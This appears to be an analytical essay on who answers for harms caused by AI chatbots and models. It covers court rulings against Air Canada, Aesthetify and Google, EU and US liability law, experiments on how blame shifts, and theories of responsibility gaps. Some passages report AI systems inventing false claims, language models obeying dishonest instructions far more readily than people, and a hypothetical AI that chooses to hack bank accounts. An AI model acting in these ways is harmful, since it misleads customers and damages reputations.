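The famous ruling carries little legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used. Rivers therefore did not examine how the airline had built or tested the system before finding that it had not taken reasonable care. Barry Sookman considers the decision a small step from earlier law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed tools.

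### The clinic whose data were correct

The German company Aesthetify offers minor cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not recognised specialist titles in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training.

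Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent Aesthetify a formal warning. The company switched the chatbot off at once. It then had it instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But the company refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, so the association sued.

Aesthetify mainly argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this on 12 May 2026. It compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. Nobody at the provider decides what each of those contracts contains, yet Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated assembling them as the provider's own commercial conduct. The Hamm court added that Aesthetify had decisive influence over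 how the chatbot communicated, as it had shown by fixing the chatbot quickly.

Aesthetify also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, none of which contained the false titles. This didn't help, because the association was complaining about what the chatbot told the public. Correct source texts show that Aesthetify had not planned to mislead anyone, but a language model can still produce false sentences from them. Under German unfair competition law, the company is also answerable for the contractor it hired.

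The court also considered whether Aesthetify could have prevented the error, although it thought the case didn't depend on this. It found that people considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, and that a careful company would have expected the chatbot to invent an answer. Aesthetify could have added the same instruction and filter before launch.

The court banned the company from repeating the three claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered it to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning. Repairing the chatbot did not prevent the ban, because German courts normally require an undertaking backed by a penalty. The judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not yet final.

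### The search summary that accused the wrong publisher

Google shows an AI-written summary above some of its search results. In January 2026, a search for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word for "scam" produced a summary that began by confirming the suspicion. It accused the publisher of trapping customers in subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. The software had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention Verlagshaus24.

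The publisher and a related company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. By then they had found another summary with similar accusations.

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich treated a summary in Google's search engine as Google's own statement. The summary answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, advised readers what to do, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court therefore rejected Google's argument that a search engine only displays other people's information and is liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. It also denied Google the exemption that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's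 content.

The judges also considered what would happen if they accepted Google's argument. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that took some effort to disprove.

The official text of the judgment is dated 28 May 2026, though reports differ on the date. The ruling is an interim injunction, so the publishers only had to show that their case was credible, which they did partly with a sworn statement. The court banned most of the statements they had complained about, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs but awarded no damages.

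In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Google was preparing an appeal in mid-June, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how its summaries work in general.

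Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result. It refused a perfume company's request to stop a search engine's AI summaries from naming the company's trade marks in lists of cheaper imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). The court reasoned that the operator does not control what the summary contains and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that Google alone influences its algorithms.

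Two differences between the cases explain part of the disagreement. First, in trade mark law the question is whether a company used the mark in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than whether it made a statement. Second, the linked websites in the Berlin case did compare the perfumes, while no website had connected the Munich publisher with the scams. A lender's assistant is closer to the Hamm and Munich cases, because it talks about the lender's own loans and nobody would mistake its answers for a list of other people's opinions.

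### Four legal routes to the operator

The three claimants relied on different areas of law. A fourth legal basis, apparent authority, binds a firm when the firm lets someone seem entitled to act for it.

| Route | Who typically sues | What the claimant has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement (Moffatt) | A customer | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Compensation |
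| Unfair competition (Hamm) | A consumer association or competitor | A misleading statement that could affect customers' decisions | A ban |
| The operator's own statement (Munich) | The person or company described | An unlawful statement that harms their reputation | A ban |
| Apparent authority | A customer | A reasonable belief, created by the firm, that the agent could commit it | The firm has to keep the promise |

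The legal route a claimant takes affects what she can get. Suppose the lender's assistant tells our applicant that her loan is approved, and she pays a non-refundable deposit of $500 on the car. The credit officer then refuses the loan, and the best offer from another lender would cost her $1,200 more in interest. A claim for negligent misstatement should put her where she would have been without the false message, so she would recover the $500 if she gave up the car. If the message bound the lender, she could claim the loan, or the extra $1,200 if she borrowed elsewhere.

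The distinction is less clear in practice. Rivers said he was putting Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, and he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. But he awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which in effect enforced the chatbot's statement as a promise by the airline.

None of the three rulings relied on apparent authority. That doctrine traditionally concerns people, such as a shop manager who signs an order that head office had privately forbidden. Software has no legal personality, so a court might prefer to ask whether the customer could reasonably read the assistant's message as the lender's own offer. Either way, much depends on what the lender has let the customer believe. If the lender states clearly on the application page that only a credit officer can refuse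 a loan, while approvals take effect automatically, the customer has good reason to treat "approved" as final.

### Can the operator rely on customers to check?

All three operators argued that people could have discovered the truth. Air Canada pointed to the linked page, Aesthetify to the doctors' accurate profiles on its website, and Google to the sources beside its summary. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another.

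The German courts went further. Aesthetify argued that customers know AI makes mistakes, but the Hamm court knew of no such general rule. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and said the company would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. The Munich court held that a publisher does not escape liability for a false statement just because readers could disprove it. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which must be accurate for people who read no further. Neither court cited experiments on this point, but the survey by Warren and colleagues supports them, since hardly any respondents always checked answers.

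Some warnings may still help despite these rulings. The Munich court noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, and the tribunal in British Columbia never decided whether suitable contract terms would have protected Air Canada. A warning is most likely to help against a claim for negligent misstatement, because it can make reliance unreasonable. It has to tell the customer specifically what she can't rely on. "This is an estimate, and we have not approved your loan" should protect the lender much better than "AI can make mistakes", especially if the general warning appears beneath an "approved" message.

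A warning offers less protection to people outside the conversation. The Munich publisher never agreed to any terms and had no chance to decide whether to trust the summary. A warning might make a careful reader believe the accusation a little less, but the publisher could still lose customers.

An operator may not be bound by its assistant's offer if the offer is an obvious mistake. If a lender advertises interest of 8% everywhere and its assistant offers 0.08%, an applicant who realises that this is an error usually can't hold the lender to it, because contract law in many countries stops people from exploiting a mistake they know about. A smaller error is much riskier for the lender, because an offer of 7% would look like an ordinary discount and the applicant would have no reason to question it.

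The Hamm court left open whether an operator is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question. A German copyright ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal database, suggests one answer. It holds that the operators of a language model are normally responsible for its outputs, but that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes them. Simple questions do not count as provocation. In the Hamm case, the judges did not consider the first question leading, even though it named the exact title that the chatbot then confirmed. Operators can expect the exception to cover little beyond deliberate manipulation.

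### Passing the loss to the developer

The operator may have paid another company to build the interface. The contract between them decides who finally bears the loss, but it does not usually limit what the customer can claim, because the customer never signed it. Our applicant can sue the lender, and the lender can then try to recover the money from the developer.

How much the lender recovers depends on its contract with the developer. The developer might promise that its software meets a stated standard, or agree to reimburse the lender for certain claims (an indemnity). It will probably also want to cap its liability. Suppose the lender pays $100,000 a year and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the assistant gives 1,000 customers the wrong repayment terms, which costs each of them $400, the lender owes $400,000. It recovers at most $100,000 from the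 developer and bears at least $300,000 itself.

A company that wants to recover its costs from a supplier also has to prove who caused the error. Aesthetify told the court that nobody could determine whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had produced the false titles. That uncertainty did not help Aesthetify against the consumer association, and it would be an obstacle if the company tried to recover its costs from the contractor. The problem gets worse when different developers supply the interface and the expert model. If a lender's default model scored an applicant on the wrong income, the model's developer can blame the data it received, and the interface's developer can blame the way the lender connected the two systems. The lender's contracts should therefore give it access to both developers' records of what each system sent and received.

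Contracts can also make the operator responsible for its own changes. For example, if a lender rewrote the assistant's instructions to make it more enthusiastic and the assistant then started promising approvals, the lender would have a weak claim against the developer. Ideally, the contract states who has to test the whole service after either side changes something, because an interface and an expert model can each pass their own tests and still fail when used together.

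### When the developer is answerable directly

In some cases a person can sue the developer without suing the operator. A closely watched American example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and has argued that it was not the employer.

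In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. American anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. According to the complaint, employers had given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's own criteria. She rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

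The agent in this theory is the company, so the ruling doesn't treat software as a legal person, whereas Air Canada's argument seemed to. Under the ruling, a developer can share the operator's legal duties if its product makes the operator's decisions. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither order decided whether the software had discriminated.

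The theory could matter for the invented lender, whose default model approves loans by itself and proposes every refusal. American credit rules may make the argument easier, because Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions. The developer could answer that its model only supplied a number and that the lender chose the cut-off. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar defence from SCHUFA, though under data protection law.

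The European Union is also making it easier to sue developers for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

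A patient could find it very difficult to prove that an AI system was defective, so the directive gives her some help. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court can also presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

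The directive would not help our loan applicant, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a prescription assistant would have a better claim, and might be able to sue the developer of the expert model, the developer of the interface or both. An operator that sells the system under its own name can also count as a manufacturer.

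A medical chatbot raises a further difficulty because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its chatbot's advice is also just information. A patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas producing advice is what the software is for. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

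### Laws against blaming the AI

Some American states have passed laws against defences like Air Canada's. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not claim as a defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously.

The law rules out only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. A defendant can still present evidence about whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. If Aesthetify had been sued for damages in California, it could not have relied on the chatbot's autonomy, but it could have argued that nobody would have expected the false titles. The claimant would still need an ordinary legal ground for suing, such as negligence.

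Utah's law is older and narrower. Under its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a business accused of breaking a consumer protection law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The state's separate agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for its renewal service.

Utah defines generative AI roughly as a system that communicates with people and produces unscripted, human-like output. This describes the lender's assistant but not the model that returns a probability of default. Utah's rule would therefore stop the lender from blaming its assistant for a misleading promise, but it was not written for a dispute about the model's prediction. California's definition is much wider and would probably cover both the assistant and the model.

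Even without such a law, blaming the AI is a weak defence. No court in the three cases accepted it, and an AI system has no money to compensate anyone. The statutes mainly save claimants from having to argue this. They could matter more as systems act with less supervision, because operators will be able to claim more plausibly that nobody chose the harmful action.

### When the expert's judgement is wrong

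The courts could easily establish that the three interfaces were wrong, because Air Canada had a written policy, the doctors either had specialist training or did not, and the linked pages did not support the accusations. When an interface passes on an expert model's judgement, there is often no such standard to check it against. *Wer steht ein für das, was die KI sagt oder empfiehlt?* (2026), in the dental journal ZWP Zahnarzt Wirtschaft Praxis, raises the Hamm ruling in connection with AI that helps to diagnose patients and plan treatment, where this difficulty is greatest.

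Suppose a skin clinic's assistant accurately reports an expert model's judgement that a mole is harmless, but the mole turns out to be a melanoma. If the model misses 5 in 100 melanomas and dermatologists miss 10, the clinic can argue that it chose the safer method. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is generally negligent only if she failed to act as a competent doctor would have. The equivalent standard for a model is unclear. A court could compare the model with a specialist or with the best model available, or it could focus on how carefully the clinic tested the system and decided which cases to escalate.

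The reasoning from the German cases doesn't easily apply to the clinic either. The Hamm court could point to a filter that blocked a single word, and the Munich court thought that Google could compare its summary with the linked pages. The clinic can't filter out missed melanomas, and it has no source text to check the prediction against. But it does control whether to use the model, on which patients, and when a doctor has to look. A patient would therefore have a stronger case if she could show that the model had a known weakness, such as often missing melanomas on dark skin in tests, than if she could show only that it was wrong about her.

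The interface can make the operator's position worse by presenting an uncertain judgement as fact. It could accurately tell the patient, "The system found no signs of melanoma, but it misses about 5 in 100." If it says "Your mole is harmless" instead, and that proves false, a court could treat the statement much as courts treated the chatbots' answers. An assistant trained by its developer to sound reassuring may give such careless assurances even when the underlying prediction was defensible.

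A wrongly refused loan applicant is in a weaker legal position than the patient. She might well have repaid the loan, but she can't prove it, and lenders generally have no duty to lend to everyone who would repay. A mistaken forecast alone therefore gives her little to sue over. She has better grounds if the lender used false information about her, discriminated against her or gave her the wrong reasons for the refusal.

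## Who gets the blame, and who should?

A court can order the lender to compensate a customer without finding that any employee behaved badly. Outside court, people still look for someone to blame, and they may well choose the credit officer who signed the refusal. Experiments can show whom people blame, but who deserves blame depends on what each party knew, what they could have changed and what they owed the customer.

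### Handing over a decision and its blame

People can escape most of the punishment for an unfair decision by letting someone else make it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with students in Zurich who played in groups of four. One student, the decider, could give everyone five points, or give herself and a potential delegate nine each and the other two one each. She could also let the delegate choose. One of the two students who stood to lose could then give up a point to take away up to seven from the rest of the group.

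| Who chose the unfair split | Points the decider lost | Points the delegate lost |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The last row comes from a version in which the decider could delegate only to a die. Deciders in that version who made the unfair choice themselves lost 4.64 points, so delegating to the die reduced the loss, but delegating to a person reduced it much more. Deciders seem to have expected delegation to protect them, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when someone could.

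The lender's model resembles the die in the experiment, because nobody can punish it, and the officer resembles the delegate. If the results carry over, her signature protects the lender's managers from blame better than full automation would, even if her reviews never change a decision. But the delegate chose freely and gained from the unfair split, while the officer gains nothing from a wrong refusal, so people who know this may blame her less.

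In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott (2018) adapted the experiment to study a role closer to the interface's. The decider always made the choice, but in some groups a spokesperson announced it. When recipients could punish the two separately, they took an average of €1.58 from unfair deciders and €1.14 from their spokespersons. The spokespersons had received €9 from the unfair split, so recipients may have been punishing them for profiting from it.

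Recipients also punished more after a message of regret than after one that cited the decider's needs, with average penalties for deciders of €2.03 and €1.23 respectively. Garofalo and Rott think that recipients saw regret as an attempt to dodge the blame. An assistant that expresses regret to a refused applicant could therefore make her angrier with the lender, although nobody has shown that people react to software this way.

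Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants more for reporting higher die rolls, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave a machine explicit reporting rules and at most 16% when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

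In other experiments, participants wrote instructions for language models or human agents. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A manager who would never tell an officer to turn away good applicants from poor districts might tell a developer to maximise profit, and get the same result without having asked for it.

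### When one of the suspects is an AI

An employee can get more of the blame when she works with an AI than with a colleague. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,800 people to judge mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Without knowing which member had caused the mistake, participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

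Across four experiments, participants gave the employee between 7 and about 14 more points of blame when her teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being the employee themselves. They saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, which statistically accounted for part of the effect. The scale only let them divide blame between the employee and her teammate, so they could not blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI.

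Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants score each party separately instead. In one experiment, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI chooses to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI an average of 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. In another experiment, the user ordered the hacking, and the scores were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. People seem to put more blame on whoever appears to have chosen the harmful act. For a loan refusal, that could be the model that proposed it or the officer who could have stopped it.

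When a developer was added to the story, people saw the user as less of a cause, but their view of the AI did not change. If the same is true for reviewers, people will probably blame the officer less once they hear who built the model and who set her workload. An announcement that attributes the refusal to "human error" would leave out both the developer and whoever set the workload.

An AI can't pay damages, so any share of the blame it receives in a lawsuit has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault among a victim, the company running an AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. They then told the participants that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants gave the same first answer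 but revised it differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the victim lost $100,000 and the law deducts her share of the fault, the last revision reduces her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

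About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. When they answered again under a new instruction, part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had given it fault. Much of this was rescaling, but in 26 answers the victim or user got more than rescaling would explain. The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without the new instruction, so some people may have changed their minds. It also treated the operator and developer as one company, so it can't show how people would divide blame between them.

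### Doctors who disagree with the machine

Jurors may judge a human reviewer more harshly if an AI found what the reviewer missed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In a case about bleeding in the brain, 56% sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That share fell to half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

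When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear was wrong cut the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. A lender that publishes the error rate of its default-prediction model would therefore help its loan officers as well as its customers.

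The order of work also mattered in a follow-up study with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They judged a radiologist who had wrongly cleared a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Reading first can therefore protect a reviewer from blame for a mistake, whether or not it makes her more accurate.

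A doctor whose decision harms a patient seems most exposed to blame when she has departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians, about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting its advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. The German physicians' ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted it made little difference in any group.

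These results give the lender's officer another reason to confirm refusals even when she has good grounds to doubt them. If she overturns the model and is wrong, people can say she ignored a warning.

### Three arguments about who deserves it

*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists conditions that someone must meet to be responsible for an outcome, including causal control over it, a moral or legal duty concerning it, and the capacity to be held responsible. The lender's model fails the last condition. There are three well-known arguments that the people around the model may not meet the conditions either.

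The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish sets out her concept of the moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology instead. She observes that designers, managers, software and operators share control over such systems. In law and public opinion, however, people still look for an individual who was in charge, so the operator gets more blame than their control justifies.

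One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. Accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice for that situation. Clinicians may end up in a similar position. Thirteen papers in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* hold that the clinician remains responsible, while two point out that developers and workflow designers increasingly influence the decision.

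The bank experiments partly support Elish, since participants shifted responsibility to the employee without evidence that she had done anything wrong. But Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. An officer who notices that a payslip contradicts the file and signs anyway had enough control to act differently. Employers also often pay the damages, so an employee may be reprimanded or lose her job rather than pay them herself.

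In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. We normally blame a person who both caused a harm and was at fault. Large organisations build and run computer systems, so the people whose actions led directly to a harm may not be the ones who made the bad decisions. Each person's fault may also be small. Nobody then fits the usual description of a culprit, even though several people did something wrong. Nissenbaum treats this as an obstacle that institutions should overcome, not as proof that nobody is accountable.

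In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine does. On his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns can follow rules that its makers never wrote and its operators can't foresee, so nobody may have enough control over it. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

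### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is such a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. A more direct reply rejects Matthias's claim that responsibility requires prediction. The lender knows that some refusals will be wrong, even though it can't tell which. It chose to use the model anyway and can answer for that choice, much as a hospital answers for its infection rate without knowing which patients will fall ill.

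I find this reply convincing for errors of a known kind, but less so for failures that careful testing could not have revealed. The lender might still owe the applicant compensation for such a failure, but it is hard to say what the lender did wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues mention the opposite problem, Kiener's "responsibility abundance", in which responsibility is hard to assign because there are too many candidates.

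Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They argue that people use one name for several problems, and that no single legal or technical fix will solve them all. The last two columns of the table apply their distinction to the lender.

| Gap | How it could arise at the lender | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
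| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a harm | Careful tests missed a new kind of error | Compensation that doesn't depend on fault |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own part | The officer can't say why she confirmed a refusal | More time, better information and a recorded reason |
| Public accountability: citizens can't get an account from those who exercise public power | A state-owned lender can't explain its refusals to parliament | Records that an outside body can inspect |
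| Active responsibility: people don't see or act on their duty to prevent harm | Each developer assumes that the other tested the combined system | A written duty to test it |

This seems more useful than treating the gap as one problem and asking whether it exists. Compensating the applicant and enabling the officer to explain the decision she signed are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

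### An officer with 20 seconds

Suppose the lender gives its officer 20 seconds to review each refusal. She sees the score and the main factors but can't test the model or read the chat. She confirms the refusal of the applicant whose bank had wrongly frozen her account. The assistant then writes, "We have carefully considered your application and decided not to offer you a loan."

| | What they knew | What they could change | What they gained |
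|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The score and main factors | This refusal, if she had grounds | The same wage either way |
| Lender | The workload, the cut-off and past complaints | All of its procedures, and whether to use the model | Cheaper decisions and fewer defaults |
| Default model's developer | Test results, and that no input covers the reason for a late payment | The inputs and the training | Fees |
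| Assistant's developer | How the assistant collects facts and words its messages | Both, within the lender's instructions | Fees |
| Applicant | That her bank had made a mistake | Little, unless somebody asked or she appealed | Nothing |

The lender deserves the most blame because it knew that 20 seconds was too short to check anything, could have given the officer the chat, and kept the savings. The default model's developer deserves blame too if it hid the missing input or advertised the model as suitable for automatic refusals. If it clearly warned the lender to ask applicants about late payments, most of that blame moves to the lender.

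The officer had a duty but hardly any control. She would deserve more blame if she had seen the same mistake repeatedly and told nobody, because reporting it was within her power. Even then, someone who would risk her job by complaining has a better excuse than the manager who could have fixed the problem. The applicant did nothing wrong by not mentioning a fact she had no reason to think important.

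The assistant's "we" correctly implies that the lender answers for the decision. But "carefully considered", though meant to sound considerate, wrongly suggests that people weighed the applicant's case. If she later learns the officer's name, she may think worse of the officer because she imagines someone who studied her file and turned her down anyway.

Blame also doesn't have to add up to 100%, though it had to for the mock jurors. Damages need to be divided because the victim should be paid only once. But if the lender and the developer each knew about the missing input and each could have fixed it alone, both can deserve full blame.

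### Five ways to divide responsibility

An obvious proposal is to match responsibility to control. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes how a hospital in Shenzhen has done this in its rules for using AI. Under these rules, developers are liable for proven design flaws, insufficient training data and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for deployment, staff training and records. Clinicians are liable if they skip the required checks or override a correct recommendation and harm results. If both the clinician and the AI were wrong, a review divides the liability.

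The main objection is that control depends partly on the parties' own choices. A lender could avoid learning about a model's weaknesses so that it can't be expected to act on them. The rules therefore have to cover what each party should have known. The Shenzhen rules also discourage disagreeing with the model. The officer in the earlier calculation missed 70 of the model's errors and wrongly overrode 45 of its correct answers. Under rules like these, she could be solely liable for the 45 wrong overrides, while the inquiry into the 70 missed errors would cover others as well.

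Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. They worry that if every AI agent in a chain of delegation has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through all of them. Liability firebreaks would interrupt this by requiring a party either to accept liability for the rest of the chain or to ask for fresh authority. They would be stricter for irreversible tasks.

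A firebreak would work well between the lender and an outside developer, because both can read a contract and pay damages. But a party can accept liability without having control or enough money. A small developer might accept full liability to win the lender's business, then go bankrupt after the first large claim. If the lender put the firebreak at the officer's signature, the contract would create a moral crumple zone.

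Naming an accountable person gives the customer and the regulator somebody to question. Patients interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted a physician to be clearly responsible for every decision. The physicians agreed that they were responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the AI works. The main objection to naming someone is therefore that the person may be a scapegoat, but this objection is much weaker if the person has real power. British banks already have to assign areas of the business to named senior managers, whom regulators can penalise for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. At the lender, that suggests naming the head of credit rather than the officer.

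Strict liability would make the operator pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Nissenbaum recommended this for producers of consumer software. Strict liability gives the victim one party to claim from, and the operator can spread the cost over all its customers. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs, although that rule usually requires the employee to have been at fault. They suggest that if a company can't escape liability by pointing to an employee's independent judgement, it should not gain an advantage by replacing the employee with an AI.

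The objection is that strict liability for AI alone could lead to worse decisions. The model makes 10 errors in 100 applications and the officer would make 20. Suppose each error costs the customer $1,000, and a quarter of the officer's errors are careless. If the lender must pay for every AI error but only for careless human ones, it pays $10,000 when it uses the model and $5,000 when it uses the officer, even though she makes twice as many mistakes. Applying the same rule to both would remove this incentive to use the officer. That rule would still be hard to apply to loan refusals, because the lender rarely learns which ones were wrong.

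Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower rule for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. The victim could collect all the compensation she is entitled to from any one of them, and that party would have to recover the others' shares. This would help her when jurors shift blame from a rich company to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to her, because her own share of the blame still reduces what she can claim.

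Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a conversational agent designed to seem like an attentive adviser should have duties similar to those of a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. He reasons that such an agent invites the same kind of dependence. It would have to consider the user's best interest, disclose conflicts of interest and protect the user's private information. Erickson accepts that a tool may be unable to owe duties, and would instead hold the companies that design and deploy it to this standard. He also wants the agent to warn users about risky choices but leave the decision to them.

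The lender's interests conflict with the applicant's. A loyal adviser would tell her if a competitor charged less, but few lenders would build an assistant that did so. Erickson's minimum requirement is disclosure, so the assistant might say that it works for the lender, which earns more on longer loans. That would be an improvement, but people are often still influenced by advice when they know its source. A stronger requirement would forbid the assistant to recommend a loan because it is profitable for the lender, or to use the applicant's children as a sales argument.

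Even a perfectly loyal assistant could pass on a refusal based on a misleading credit record, and Erickson accepts that fiduciaries make honest mistakes. His proposal would limit how the lender uses the applicant's trust, but the lender would still need a rule for who pays when the model is wrong.
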